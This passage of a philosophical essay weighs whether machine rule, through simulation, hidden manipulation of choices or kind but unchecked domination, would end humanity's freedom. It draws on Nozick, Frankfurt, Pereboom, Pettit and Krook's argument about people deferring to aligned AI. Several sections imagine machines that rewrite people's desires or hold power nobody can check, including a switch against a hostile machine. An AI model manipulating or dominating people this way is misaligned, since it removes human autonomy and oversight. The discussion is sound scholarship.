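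Rowland did not let participants answer that the two lives were equally good, which is what a hedonist should say. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a serious mistake. In Rowland's defence, the participants also had to explain their answers, and only one of the 73 wrote that it made no difference.

Weijers and Nicholls (2018), in *Freebie Problem*, raise a further difficulty for comparisons between lives that feel the same. If both lives are equally happy, choosing the real one means giving up no happiness. Anyone who thinks there is even a slight chance that reality matters should therefore choose it, just as you might accept a free umbrella on a fairly clear day. So Rowland's result can show that people give reality some weight, but not how much.

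Most of these results fit the view that contact with reality makes a life better, but pleasure counts for more. Rowland suggests that many people hold this view, and it explains why far more of De Brigard's students chose to leave the machine for Monaco than for prison. On this view, a simulated life is worse than an equally happy real one, but extra happiness can make up the difference. That gives little support to the idea that life in a simulation would be as bad as extinction.

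How people feel about the machine may also depend on which part of reality they would lose. Hindriks and Douven (2018), in *Nozick's experience machine*, compared the machine with a pill that produces pleasant experiences. The pill changes how you feel but not how you perceive the world, and 53 per cent of participants accepted it, compared with 29 per cent for the machine. Perhaps people would rather have feelings that don't fit the real world than lose contact with it, or perhaps they are just more used to pills.

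De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, still explains the refusals by status quo bias and risk aversion. He also points to virtual environments such as Second Life, where users find meaning and fulfilment. But these users know that they are in a simulation, meet real people there, and can log off, so their contentment is little evidence of what it would be like to spend a lifetime alone in Nozick's tank.

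### Cypher's bargain

In *The Matrix*, the rebel Cypher makes a deal with Agent Smith while eating a steak in the simulation. He knows the steak isn't real, and after nine years outside he no longer cares. He agrees to hand over Morpheus if the machines put him back in a pod, wipe his memory and make him rich and important. Another rebel kills him before they can do it.

Viewers have good reason to dislike Cypher, because he murders his friends. If he had returned to a pod without betraying anyone, he would look much more like somebody plugging into Nozick's machine. But Nozick does not want us to compare the machine with a dreadful alternative, and Cypher's alternative is a cold ship, bad food and machines that hunt him. Most of De Brigard's students would not leave the machine for a prison cell. Like them, Cypher may value reality, but not enough to accept such a bad life.

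If the machines had kept their side of the deal, Cypher's life would have felt no different from that of someone born in a pod, such as Pryor's office worker Jeremy. Both would eat virtual steak without knowing they were in a simulation. But Cypher chose the Matrix for his own reasons, knowing what it was, while Jeremy never had the chance to refuse. If they both woke up, Jeremy could complain that the machines had made him a captive, but Cypher could not, because they had done what he asked.

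Cypher would still be under the machines' control in the simulation he chooses, though. They could change the deal at any time, and he would not remember having made one. By contrast, users of Nozick's 1974 machine come out every two years and could presumably decline to go back. Some of Weijers's students gave these breaks as a reason to refuse the machine, because coming out would be depressing, but the breaks keep users in charge by letting them change their minds. Cypher gives up that chance when he asks to remember nothing.

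### Scripted lives and shared ones

Nozick says that people on the machine would not choose anything, but this is true of only some simulations. In a scripted one, a woman who wants to teach a child to read would experience being patient, having a good idea and hearing the child read a whole sentence for the first time, but the program would have fixed all of it before she got into the tank. Nozick's 1989 version allows for an optional random device to make life less predictable, which might surprise her but would not give her a choice.

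In an interactive machine, she would have to work out how to teach this particular pupil, and she might lose her temper. She would be making decisions, but the pupil would be a program with no inner life. In the Matrix, the pupil is a child in another pod, who really learns to read.

Nozick also considers a shared version, in which everyone floats in the same tank and the machine gives them matching parts of one illusion. He finds this less objectionable than being alone, but he still objects because we want our world to be real as well as shared. He doesn't say whether the people in the tank can affect each other. If the machine has scripted everyone's part, two friends might have matching experiences of a quarrel that neither of them started. People in the Matrix can affect each other, so one friend could start the quarrel and the other could walk out.

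Most of Nozick's case does not apply to a simulation like that. Its inhabitants do things to one another, and they can be brave or unkind. His objection that people built the world still applies. So does the objection that the inhabitants don't know where they are, though it is weaker if Chalmers is right that most of their everyday beliefs are true. If life in the Matrix is much worse than ordinary life, being simulated is probably not the main reason.

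The surveys can't confirm this, because the stories about Boris don't mention whether he would meet real people in the machine, and the participants in Weijers's 2018 survey knew that they wouldn't meet any.

### If everyone plugged in

Nozick mentions that everyone might plug in, but only to tell readers not to worry about who would service the machines. Would everyone plugging in be a kind of suicide for the species?

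The word might suit a generation that chose the tanks, as Cypher did, but not people whom machines had put there or anyone born there later. A child who grew up in a scripted machine could not lose her character, because she would never have had the chance to form one. And if people in their separate tanks had no children, the species would go biologically extinct within a lifetime. Humanity could end this way without dying only if something kept breeding people and raising them in scripted tanks.

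In that future, Nozick's remark seems to apply better to the species than to one person. A choir can go on after one singer plugs in, but if everybody plugs in, there are no choirs, marriages, parliaments or sciences, because these all need people who act on each other. The firefighter keeps her courage while she sleeps, but a parliament does not govern while its members are all dreaming separately.

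Still, an activity can stop without being lost. If the last thousand speakers of a language each lay in a tank dreaming of conversations, they would not be speaking it to each other, but they would all still know it and could start talking again once they got out. Their grandchildren, raised in tanks where every conversation was scripted, might never have learned to speak it themselves.

None of this describes the Matrix, where people sing in choirs and argue in parliaments. A defender of the extinction argument therefore cannot apply Nozick's remark to the film, but only to a future in which machines script people's lives and keep them apart.

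In a 2021 study at a Chinese university, Inglis asked participants about a future in which every sentient being is on a machine that gives a constant high, something like heroin's, with no simulated world. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that only 5.3 per cent thought this a good future that we should desire. It warns that a question about everyone may bring in moral judgements that have nothing to do with well-being. This is a problem for testing hedonism, but much less of one for finding out what people think of the future as a whole. A bigger problem is that Inglis's machine doesn't simulate activities such as writing a novel or making friends, so people might reject it and still accept Nozick's.

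The whole species could enter experience machines without anyone deciding that it should. If people did what they told Weijers they would do, each person who entered a machine would give her friends and family a reason to follow. Weijers also imagines the last human left, who can choose between the real places she knows and a simulation of the people she has lost. He expects her to choose the simulation, though he has not tested this. By then humanity would have no collective say over its future, even though no machine had taken that say away.

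## The hidden controller: when a choice is not one's own

The machines in *The Matrix* and in Nozick's thought experiment mostly shape what people experience. A machine could also shape what people choose, perhaps without anyone noticing.

Suppose machines rule a town where Joan and Colin are neighbours. Colin has told Joan in confidence that he is hiding a fugitive in his attic, and the machines want her to report him. Joan has resented Colin for years because of a hedge. One morning she thinks it over, decides that he deserves it, and reports him.

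Two versions of the story add a hidden controller. In the first, a watching machine monitors Joan's brain. If she had been about to keep Colin's secret, the machine would have made her decide to report him. She decided to report him anyway, so it did nothing. In the second, a writing machine gave Joan the resentment that she acted on. In both versions, Joan thinks she made up her own mind.

### The machine that only watches

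With the watching machine in place, Joan could not have kept the secret. Many philosophers would once have concluded that she was not responsible for giving it away, because they accepted the principle of alternate possibilities. This principle holds that a person is responsible for what she has done only if she could have done otherwise. Frankfurt argues in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969) that the principle is false.

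Frankfurt thinks the principle looks true because of the examples people usually have in mind. When a robber threatens a cashier, the threat makes her hand over the money and also leaves her no reasonable alternative. Frankfurt separates these two effects. Suppose Jones has decided to do something for his own reasons, and then somebody threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it. If Jones panics, forgets his decision and acts out of fear, he is not responsible for what he does. But if he acts only for his original reasons, even though he would have given in to the threat if necessary, he seems just as responsible as he would have been without the threat.

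A critic might say that Jones could still have defied the threat and accepted the penalty. So Frankfurt introduces Black, who wants Jones to act a certain way but would rather not reveal his involvement. Black can tell what Jones is about to decide, perhaps because Jones's face always twitches before one decision and never before the other. If Jones were about to decide the wrong way, Black would use a potion, hypnosis or direct interference with his nerves to change the decision. Jones decides the right way on his own, and Black does nothing. Frankfurt adds in a footnote that a machine could do Black's job.

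Joan is in the same position as Jones. She could not have kept the secret, but that is not why she gave it away. Without the machine, she would have done the same thing because of the same hedge. If Colin confronted her, it would be a poor excuse to say that a machine would have made her do it anyway.

Frankfurt replaces the principle with the claim that a person is not responsible for something if she did it *only* because she could not have done otherwise. This excuses Joan if she was about to keep the secret and the machine stepped in, but not if the machine did nothing.

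### How the machine knows when to act

The main objection to Frankfurt is the "dilemma defence" developed by the philosophers Robert Kane, David Widerker and Carl Ginet. Gregg Caruso's *Précis of Derk Pereboom's Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life* explains that it concerns the sign the controller uses to decide whether to act. Suppose Joan always blushes just before she decides to do something kind, and the machine monitors her for a blush, but this morning she doesn't blush.

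If the lack of a blush guarantees that Joan will report Colin, something has settled her decision before she makes it. An incompatibilist will then deny that she is responsible, and Frankfurt cannot assume that she is without begging the question. If it doesn't guarantee this, Joan could still have decided to keep the secret without blushing, and the machine would not have intervened in time, so she could have done otherwise.

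Derk Pereboom, a free will sceptic who agrees with Frankfurt that moral responsibility doesn't require alternatives, tries to avoid the dilemma by changing the sign that triggers the intervention. In his example, Joe is thinking of claiming an illegal tax deduction. He could decide against it only for moral reasons, and only if he first paid close attention to them, though even then he might still claim it. A neuroscientist has put a device in Joe's brain that would make him cheat if he began to pay that much attention. He never does, and he cheats without any interference.

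Joe's inattention does not determine his decision, because at any moment he could have started to pay attention. He had that alternative, but he had no idea that taking it would trigger the device and so let him escape blame. Pereboom thinks an alternative can explain why a person is to blame only if they have some sense that taking it would leave them blameless.

This also answers the "flicker of freedom" reply described in *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise*, that the person could at least have given the sign that triggers the device. Joan could have blushed, but she doesn't blush on purpose and has no idea that a blush would free her from blame.

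A watching machine could use Joe's sign with Joan, and step in only if she began to think seriously about what would happen to the fugitive. She thinks about the hedge instead, so the machine does nothing. Its designers would have to be right that Joan never does anything kind on a whim, which is easier to stipulate in a thought experiment than to know about a neighbour. Not all compatibilists accept Frankfurt's strategy. *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities*, written by a compatibilist, calls it a bad argument that should not persuade anyone who starts from the commonsense view that responsibility requires alternatives.

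### Guiding an act without having alternatives

John Martin Fischer distinguishes two kinds of control. Joan has *guidance control* if her act comes from her own way of reasoning, and that reasoning responds to reasons. She has *regulative control* if she could also have guided herself to do something else. With the machine watching, she keeps guidance control but loses regulative control.

Joan's ordinary reasoning responds to reasons, since it would have led her to keep quiet if the fugitive had been her nephew. The watching machine would have overruled her, but the machine would then have produced the decision, so the override is not evidence about how her own reasoning works.

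Suppose everyone in town has a watching machine and none of the machines has ever had to step in. If Frankfurt and Fischer are right, everyone still has free will. But everyone also has a master, at least if the machines are agents, just as the wife of Pettit's kind husband does. Frankfurt and Pettit can both be right, because people can be responsible for what they do even if a power that is never used makes them unfree.

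The town has also lost some of its collective self-rule. If the residents voted on whether to keep the machines, they might all vote yes, each for her own reasons. They would be responsible for their votes, but they could not have voted the machines out. In this way, humanity could lose the power to choose a different future even though nobody had tampered with anyone's will.

### Professor Plum

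Frankfurt's argument deals with the worry that determinism leaves people without alternatives. But Fischer's *Responsibility and Control* (1982) points out that an incompatibilist can accept this argument and still think that determinism rules out responsibility. Pereboom takes this position because he thinks that responsibility depends on where an action comes from, and that nobody is responsible for an action determined by causes beyond her control.

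Pereboom's four-case argument is about Professor Plum, who kills White for selfish reasons. Pereboom sets out the first case in *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*. Neuroscientists press a button just before Plum starts to think about what to do. This makes his reasoning so selfish that he is certain to decide to kill White, and without it he would have decided not to. Plum still meets the conditions that compatibilists usually set for free will. He approves of his desire to kill, he could resist it, he is often selfish anyway, and he would have decided differently if his reasons had been different.

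The neuroscientists interfere only briefly, because someone under constant control might not count as an agent. Critics including Demetriou (2010), in *The Soft-Line Solution to Pereboom's Four-Case Argument*, have raised this problem. Pereboom compares the button to a bad smell or disappointing news, which can make people behave worse without turning them into puppets. In Joan's story, the writing machine would heighten her resentment for a few minutes on the morning she decides.

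In the second case, the neuroscientists program Plum at the beginning of his life so that he will grow up to reason selfishly and eventually kill White, and then they leave him alone. The writing machine could likewise have designed Joan from the start to hold a grudge against Colin.

In the third case, which has no neuroscientists, Plum grows up in a selfish society that teaches him to reason in the same way, and he kills White. Similarly, Joan might have grown up on a street where everybody bore grudges.

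In the fourth case, Plum lives in an ordinary world where determinism is true. Nobody has manipulated him or trained him to be selfish, but the usual mixture of causes makes him selfish enough to kill White. In such a world, Joan's resentment would come from her temperament and the hedge.

Pereboom thinks Plum is clearly not responsible when the neuroscientists press the button. He sees no difference from one case to the next, across all four, that could make Plum responsible. He concludes that Plum is not responsible in the fourth case, which is set in the ordinary world, and that if determinism is true, neither is anyone else. He does not claim that compatibilists who react differently to the cases are irrational, and says only that the argument may persuade undecided people.

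### Could the manipulated Joan be free?

De Marco and Cyr divide the replies into two groups in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*. Philosophers who give "hard-line" replies hold that the manipulated person may be responsible after all, while those who give "soft-line" replies hold that she is not and look for a difference between her and ordinary people.

The best-known hard-line reply is Michael McKenna's, in *A hard-line reply to Pereboom's four-case manipulation argument* (2008). McKenna runs Pereboom's argument backwards, starting with the ordinary Plum. An open-minded person has no decisive reason to say that this Plum isn't responsible, so she should be undecided. If there is no relevant difference between the cases, she should also be undecided about the Plum whose neuroscientists pressed a button.

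McKenna adds that people sometimes change radically without foreseeing or controlling it, as some new parents and religious converts report. A new father who suddenly cares about his baby more than anything else didn't choose to, but he still deserves credit for getting up at three in the morning. McKenna also grants that people manipulated partway through their lives are responsible for less than the rest of us, because they are not responsible for the character they act from. On this view, Joan could be to blame for reporting Colin without being to blame for resenting him.

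The hard line is much less attractive in a case by Alfred Mele. Sally is one of the kindest people on earth. One night, while she sleeps, psychologists replace her values with a murderer's but leave her memory intact. When she wakes up, she is surprised to find that she wants to kill her neighbour. She reflects on the desire, finds that it fits her values, and kills him that afternoon. It is hard to believe that she is as much to blame as a murderer who spent years making himself cruel. Cyr thinks compatibilists should say that in some cases like this the person is responsible, but to a lesser degree.

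Fischer suggests that our reactions to these cases are really about autonomy, and that a person can be responsible without it. If so, Sally might be to blame for the murder even though she no longer lives by her own values. A machine that rewrote people's values would then threaten their autonomy more than their free will.

How often the machine intervenes also matters. *What Makes a Manipulated Agent Unfree?* (Sripada, 2011) quotes a 1975 passage in which Frankfurt imagines a devil who is also a neurologist. Frankfurt thinks a person can act freely if the devil gives him a stable character and then mostly leaves him alone, but not if the devil keeps intervening. Even hard-liners can therefore agree that a machine that rewrote Joan every morning would take away her free will.

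### Looking for a difference

One soft-line reply is that manipulation differs from ordinary causation because someone else intends the result. The neuroscientists want Plum to kill White, whereas no manipulator intends an ordinary person's actions. De Marco and Cyr test this with Natalie, who is as kind as Sally until an electromagnetic storm over her house changes her values in the same way. If Natalie isn't responsible for the murder she then commits, a manipulator's intentions can't be the whole explanation.

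Another reply appeals to "bypassing". *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* lists the abilities that manipulation bypasses, including the abilities to assess one's values critically and to endorse and sustain them. The psychologists and the storm both bypassed these abilities. The writing machine does too, because it gives Joan the resentment without giving her anything to assess. If the machines had instead shown her a cruel letter that Colin had written about her, she could have asked whether it was genuine, or decided that it was too old to matter.

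Bypassing does not apply to people who are designed from the start. In another of Mele's cases, a goddess creates a zygote knowing that it will grow into a man called Ernie, who will do a certain thing thirty years later. She can't have bypassed Ernie's abilities, because he didn't have any yet. Fischer accepts that manipulation at the start of life is compatible with responsibility, and says that Plum is responsible in the second case but not in the first. Pereboom replies that the button leaves Plum's reasoning as much his own as a bad smell would.

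A stronger reply is that the button stops Plum from acting at all. In *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, Buckareff argues that when someone directly manipulates a person, the resulting behavior isn't an exercise of her intentional agency. If he is right, people under a writing machine would lose more than free will.

It would not be enough for the machine to leave some things undetermined. De Marco and Cyr describe Paru, whose manipulators change her values as Sally's did. Nothing settles in advance whether Paru will kill one of her twin neighbours, kill the other or faint. She still doesn't seem responsible for the murder. Cases like this are awkward for libertarians, who think we have free will and that it is incompatible with determinism, because Paru can meet the conditions they usually set.

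### How people judge manipulated agents

These arguments rely heavily on what seems true of people in imagined cases, and philosophers with a theory to defend are not the most neutral judges. Several experimenters have asked other people what they think about such cases.

Sripada gave 240 people on Mechanical Turk a story about Bill, who hates Mrs White, thinks clearly about his options, kills her and fully approves of what he has done. Half the participants read that a scientist had taken Bill from an orphanage as a baby and raised him to want Mrs White dead. The others read that the scientist had planned to do this, but a family adopted Bill at the last minute and he came to hate her by chance. Among those who read the version without manipulation, 91 per cent agreed that Bill killed her of his own free will, compared with 36 per cent of those who read that the scientist had raised him.

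To find out why, Sripada also had participants rate whether Bill had false or limited information and whether the killing reflected who he was deep down. The more they thought that his upbringing had damaged him in these ways, the less free they thought he was. In a statistical model, these judgements accounted for 82 per cent of the effect of the manipulation, and the remaining effect was not significant. Sripada then gave another 120 people an extra paragraph explaining that Bill had learned about morality, knew the truth about Mrs White and was not in the grip of an irresistible impulse. With this addition, 66 per cent said that Bill acted of his own free will.

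Sripada concludes that people react to the damage to Bill's mind, as compatibilists would expect, and not to the fact that Bill didn't choose his own values. The second study gives him some support, though 66 per cent is still well below 91. The statistical model is less convincing. It measured damage partly by whether participants agreed that Bill killed "only because Dr. Z wanted him to". Participants who had read that Dr Z never raised Bill could hardly agree, whatever they thought about free will. People may also have decided first that Bill was unfree and then inferred that the killing did not reflect the real Bill. Björnsson's *Outsourcing the Deep Self* cites other critics who think that Sripada misused this kind of model or that it makes wrong predictions.

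Feltz (2013), in *Pereboom and premises*, tested the Plum argument in two experiments. The general pattern of answers did not support Pereboom's predictions. People gave significantly different ratings of free will, responsibility and blame in the four cases. When Feltz replaced the manipulator with a brain tumour, ratings of responsibility fell less. This is evidence that many people see differences where Pereboom sees none. But Pereboom chose the manipulation cases because he expected them to produce a stronger reaction than determinism alone, so different first reactions don't refute him. His argument depends on people finding, on reflection, that nothing justifies the difference.

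Murray and Lombrozo (2017), in *Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility*, investigated which part of manipulation people react to. They ran seven experiments with 480 participants each, using six stories. In one story, something falls into a businessman's coffee at a Manhattan café and causes him to knock over a table in order to kill a man called Cedric. The experimenters varied what fell, who dropped it and what that person intended. Participants rated on a seven-point scale how much the businessman caused the death, had free will, was morally responsible and deserved blame. The experimenters then averaged the answers across all six stories.

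People in the businessman's position scored 5.7 when a pigeon dropped a nut and he would rather kill than get scalded, but 3.5 when a tourist dropped a drug that made him want to kill. Scores did not differ significantly by whether the one who started the chain of events was human, acted on purpose or foresaw what the other person would do. The average fell slightly, from 4.9 to 4.5, when the one who started it *intended* the other person's action.

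In the sixth experiment, the score fell from 5.4 to 4.9 when the tourist intended the death as well. The seventh repeated the condition that had scored 4.9 with new participants, and the score was 5.4, so the effect of intending the death may be partly chance. The drug had a much larger effect. The score was 5.4 when the tourist meant to cause the death by dropping a nut and 3.6 when he meant to cause it with the drug.

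Murray and Lombrozo conclude that people see bypassing as the greatest threat to responsibility. They think Pereboom's comparison fails because determinism does not bypass anybody's reasoning. However, the drug made the businessman "desperately want to kill someone", while Plum has no irresistible desire and still weighs his reasons. The experiment is good evidence about people whom a drug drives to murder, but weaker evidence about Plum, or about a writing machine that gave Joan only a little extra resentment.

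The results do fit the difference between the writing machine and the machines in *The Matrix*, which mostly change people's surroundings, as the tourist did with the nut.

### If nobody is free already

Suppose Pereboom is right and Joan wouldn't be responsible for reporting Colin even if no machine had ever touched her. Then the writing machine hasn't taken away her free will, because she never had any.

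He also has to reject libertarianism to reach this conclusion. Suppose Joan's reasons for and against reporting Colin are equally strong, and nothing determines what she decides. Caruso's *Précis* explains Pereboom's objection that nothing about Joan would then settle whether she reports him, so she would lack the control that responsibility requires. Libertarians could reply that Joan herself, rather than any event inside her, causes the decision. Pereboom thinks this might give her enough control but does not fit our best physics.

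Few philosophers accept his conclusion. About 11 per cent of respondents to the 2020 PhilPapers Survey accepted or leaned towards the view that there is no free will, while about 59 per cent favoured compatibilism. *Experimental Philosophy and the Problem of Free Will* (2011) reports that non-philosophers tend to say determinism would undermine responsibility when the question is abstract, but not when they read about a particular wrongdoer.

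Rejecting scepticism is not enough to defend the extinction argument, though. A hard-liner may say that Joan keeps her free will even after the machine has written her resentment, in which case the machine has again taken nothing. If "freedom" in the argument means free will, its defender needs a view on which ordinary people have free will but people whose desires a machine has written do not. Bypassing theorists hold such a view, and a libertarian could too. Even then, the argument would not cover every hidden controller. A machine that only watched would not take away free will on Frankfurt's view, and perhaps neither would one that designed people before they were born.

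### What a sceptic can still lose

Pereboom denies that anyone has the free will needed for "basic desert", which means deserving blame or praise just for having done something, regardless of any good it might do to blame or praise them. He thinks people can still deliberate rationally, have moral relationships and live meaningful lives. A sceptic about free will can therefore ask questions about Joan other than whether she deserves blame.

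She can ask whether Joan is able to change her mind. Suppose Colin begs Joan to think about what the machines will do to the fugitive. An ordinary grudge over the hedge might give way, because the hedge stays the same whatever Colin says. The writing machine, however, could add more resentment whenever he seemed to be persuading her.

The philosopher Eddy Nahmias has raised a similar point against Pereboom. People may judge the manipulated Plum differently because they assume that the neuroscientists would press harder if he started to resist. Pereboom responds by limiting their equipment to fifteen units of selfishness, just enough to settle this decision. That makes Plum a fairer test of determinism but a poor model of life under machine rulers, who would have no reason to accept such a limit. Even if determinism is true, having a character that earlier causes produced is different from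 having one that somebody keeps adjusting.

Autonomy can survive scepticism for a similar reason. It might require only that Joan can examine her resentment and get rid of it if she finds it petty, not that she is the ultimate source of her values, which nobody could be in a determined world. That ability has causes, as her ability to swim does, but she still has it. The writing machine could take it away. On Frankfurt's account of which motives are ours, however, the machine might leave her autonomous by making her approve of the resentment, so a defender of the extinction argument has a reason to prefer an account that rules out bypassing.

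People can be independent of a master and govern themselves collectively whether or not anyone deserves praise or blame. A sceptic who thinks no voter deserves either can still see that the town watched by machines cannot vote them out.

She can also say that the town's situation is bad. Pereboom distinguishes telling someone that she ought to have acted differently, which implies that she could have, from saying that something ought to be the case. For example, Larry ought to win the lottery after years of undeserved misfortune, though nobody has a duty to make him win. In this sense a sceptic can say that machines ought not to dominate humanity, so she can still accept the evaluative reading of the extinction argument. But she can't count deserved credit for human achievements among the things the machines would destroy.

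The extinction argument then need not rely on free will. Its first premise would be that humanity consists partly of people's ability to examine and change their aims, alone and together. Its second would be that machines could permanently end this ability by continually rewriting what people want. A sceptic about free will could accept both premises, and so could a compatibilist who thought that Joan was still to blame for what she did to Colin.

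If machines wrote people's desires, it would also be easier to explain why the loss is permanent. People escape from the Matrix because some of them refuse it, whereas these machines could make sure that nobody ever wanted to leave. But this version of the argument does not apply to captives whose minds the machines leave alone, like most of those in the film.

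## The kind master: being ruled well by a machine

A machine that keeps rewriting people's desires constantly interferes with them. A kinder machine might rule people but hardly ever interfere, or interfere only for their own good. Political theorists in the republican tradition have long argued about a similar case, the slave with a kind owner.

Suppose a slave called Davus keeps bees, chooses his own friends and goes to bed when he likes. His owner is good-natured and has not given him an order for years, though the owner could legally whip or sell him tomorrow.

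If freedom is the absence of interference, Davus has a lot of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* points out awkward consequences of this view. Davus would be freer than a cruel owner's slaves, and he would become freer still as he got better at reading his owner's moods and staying on his good side. Republicans agree that these things make Davus better off, but deny that they make him freer. Frederick Douglass, a former slave, wrote that "it was slavery—not its mere incidents—that I hated".

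Davus, like the wife of Pettit's kind husband, is unfree because someone has unchecked, or "arbitrary", power over him. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) traces this idea to Rome, where the law ideally protected a free person's choices across a standard range of matters, whatever anyone else wanted him to do. A slave had no such protection, however much his owner let him do.

In Pettit's later work, power is "arbitrary" when the people under it do not control it. It can be arbitrary even when it is predictable, since a slave who can predict a whipping is no freer for that. Suppose Andrea gives Bob the key to her alcohol cupboard and tells him not to return it without a day's notice, even if she begs. Bob then has power over Andrea, but on her terms, so it is not arbitrary. The political theorist Frank Lovett instead calls power arbitrary unless it is reliably controlled by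 effective rules that everybody knows about. If a machine always followed published rules that nobody was able to change, its power might be arbitrary by Pettit's definition but not by Lovett's.

### How likely is the whip?

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer disagree with Pettit. In *Liberal vs. Republican Notions of Freedom*, Shnayderman writes that they see freedom as simply the absence of interference. Moen, who defends their side, explains that you are free to do something as long as nobody prevents you.

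Carter and Kramer can still explain why slaves usually have little freedom. Davus can keep bees, and he can tell his owner what he thinks of him, but he probably can't do both, because the owner would take away the hives. Carter and Kramer count such combinations when they judge how free somebody is, so how much freedom Davus loses depends on how likely his owner is to react. The philosopher Goldwater explains that this makes the connection between slavery and unfreedom a matter of probability, whereas Pettit thinks slaves are unfree by definition.

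Goldwater argues that supposed cases of unfreedom without interference actually involve interference. The law interferes with Davus, for example, by stopping him from leaving the estate.

Kramer has a better example, without slavery. A giant who grows up in a village is so much stronger and cleverer than everyone else that he could easily take it over, but he finds the idea repugnant and goes to live alone in the hills. Kramer thinks the villagers are no less free because of him. A very powerful machine that had no wish to rule anyone would be in the giant's position.

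Pettit replies that there is more than one way to make interference unlikely. A village could hope that the giant stays gentle, or it could find a way to restrain him. Republicans want restraint because they aim to reduce a master's power, not just to make him kinder.

*Preserving Republican Freedom*, which Pettit wrote with Lovett, takes probability into account. It accepts that nothing can rule out interference altogether, and calls for protections that make interference as unlikely as possible in *each* scenario where someone has the power to interfere.

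Suppose the machine that runs the town of Ashby has a 1 per cent chance of turning hostile this year, and nothing could stop it if it did. The machine that runs Barton has a 50 per cent chance, but the residents have a switch that would stop it 98 times out of 100. The chance of hostile interference is 1 per cent in both towns, so if only likelihood matters, their residents are equally free. On Lovett and Pettit's test, Barton is safer from domination, because the switch would probably protect its people if their machine turned hostile. In Ashby, people are safe only if the machine doesn't turn hostile. It would still be reasonable to prefer Ashby, since nobody there has to live with a machine that has an even chance of becoming an enemy.

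The disagreement matters less over a long period. If Ashby's risk stays at 1 per cent a year, the chance that its machine turns hostile within a century is about 63 per cent. Carter and Kramer therefore have their own reason to worry about a kind machine that rules forever. They have to disagree with Pettit only if the machine's kindness is practically certain to last.

But this part of Pettit's view also causes trouble for the extinction argument. Many religious people believe in a perfectly good God who could interfere with anyone at any time. If unchecked power takes away people's freedom however kind it is, and humanity cannot exist without that freedom, these believers would have to conclude that humanity has never existed. A defender of the argument might reply that domination is a political idea and covers only powers that people could in principle check, but then a machine too powerful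 for anyone to check would not dominate people either.

A kind machine's subjects might also approve of its rule. *Non-domination and pure negative liberty (2012)* argues that Pettit's answer to Carter and Kramer makes it hard for him to deny that domination leaves a person's freedom intact if she regards it as consistent with her own best interests. But Pettit has a reason to deny this, since Davus could be fond of his owner and grateful to him and still be a slave.

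### Being below a machine

In *The Pecking Order* (2023), the philosopher Niko Kolodny sympathises with much of what republicans say but doubts that freedom explains it. Kolodny thinks Davus's complaint is about being another person's inferior. His owner has power and authority over him and is held in higher regard, and Davus cannot get away. Davus would have less to complain about if he could leave whenever he liked, even if his owner had the same powers over him while he stayed.

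The two explanations give similar results on a Roman farm, but not when the master is a machine. Kolodny is concerned with people who stand below other natural persons, and a machine that had the same power over everybody would leave them equal to one another. In *Replies*, Kolodny considers power that comes from material and symbolic frameworks rather than from any individual. He suggests that one natural remedy is to change the frameworks so that they give nobody more power, authority or unmerited regard than others. A society run by a machine could meet that standard even if no human in it had any power.

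Pettit's account helps explain what is wrong with such a society. Its people have lost their independence, even if they are all equally dependent.

Kolodny may still be right about part of what makes human slavery so bad. Davus's owner is a man like him, with no better claim to be in charge, and being ruled by such a man is insulting as well as dangerous. A machine's rule might be less insulting. If so, calling people the slaves of a machine exaggerates one part of what is wrong with their situation.

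### A guardian for everyone

Krook uses the comparison with slavery anyway. His argument rests on four assumptions:

1. Humans have free will and autonomy, and losing autonomy is an existential threat for which no reward can adequately compensate.
2. AI is improving exponentially and will become smarter than humans at a wide range of tasks.
3. People will hand over more and more decisions to AI, until it no longer makes sense for them to run their own lives and get worse results.
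4. Once machines make the important decisions, institutions will resist letting humans make them.

Krook imagines a future in which AI is aligned with human interests, and people who do what it tells them have better careers and love lives. People can decide for themselves and do worse, or obey and become, in his words, "something of a slave".

He argues that people have already started to hand over decisions. Spotify picks their songs, and the head of the dating app Bumble has explored letting users' chatbots date each other to test compatibility. One user of the chatbot Replika says the two of them often make decisions together, including about complex problems.

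But people can take good advice without losing their autonomy. A patient who always follows her doctor's recommendations, because the doctor is nearly always right, can still be living by her own values. She would lose her autonomy if she couldn't refuse, or if she could no longer tell whether the advice served what she cared about. To show that taking advice leads to a loss of autonomy, Krook needs his fourth assumption, or his further claim that people lose unused skills as they lose unused muscle.

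He cites a survey by Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues, in which 319 knowledge workers described 936 occasions when they had used generative AI at work. Workers who had more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking. This fits Krook's claim, but the workers were judging their own thinking, and the survey does not show that any of them had become unable to think critically.

If no reward can replace autonomy, it is also odd that an AI aligned with human interests would take it away. Such an AI would protect it, perhaps by giving advice only when people asked. Krook's best answer is that the AI need not take anything. If a hospital let its surgeons overrule a machine that was usually right, patients would go elsewhere and insurers would complain. The hospital would soon forbid surgeons to overrule the machine, however willing it was to defer. And an AI that deferred to people but could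 overrule them would be another gentle giant, so Pettit would still count them as less than free.

### The happy slave

Krook compares people under this AI to the "happy slaves" of pro-slavery writing. In 1857 George Fitzhugh claimed that the slaves of the American South were the happiest people in the world, and the following year James Henry Hammond told the Senate that they were happy and content. Krook answers that a captive can never truly be happy and that nothing can adequately compensate for the loss of autonomy.

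These two claims are independent. If captives can never be happy, Fitzhugh was wrong about the facts, whatever autonomy is worth. If nothing can make up for lost autonomy, slavery would be wrong even if he had been right about how the slaves felt.

Krook bases the claim about happiness partly on Douglass, who wrote that slaves sang most when they were most unhappy. That is good evidence that visitors to plantations misunderstood the singing. But the slaves were whipped and hungry, and their children were sold, so their misery does not show that people whom a machine kept healthy, safe and among friends would also be miserable.

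Krook also mentions Stockholm syndrome, accepting that a captive may feel "a form of happiness" but denying that it is real happiness. This makes his claim very hard to test, because nothing a contented captive said or did could count against it. One could argue instead that a captive's desires may have shrunk to fit her captivity. That is a reason to doubt that her happiness shows how well her life is going, but not a reason to deny that she is happy.

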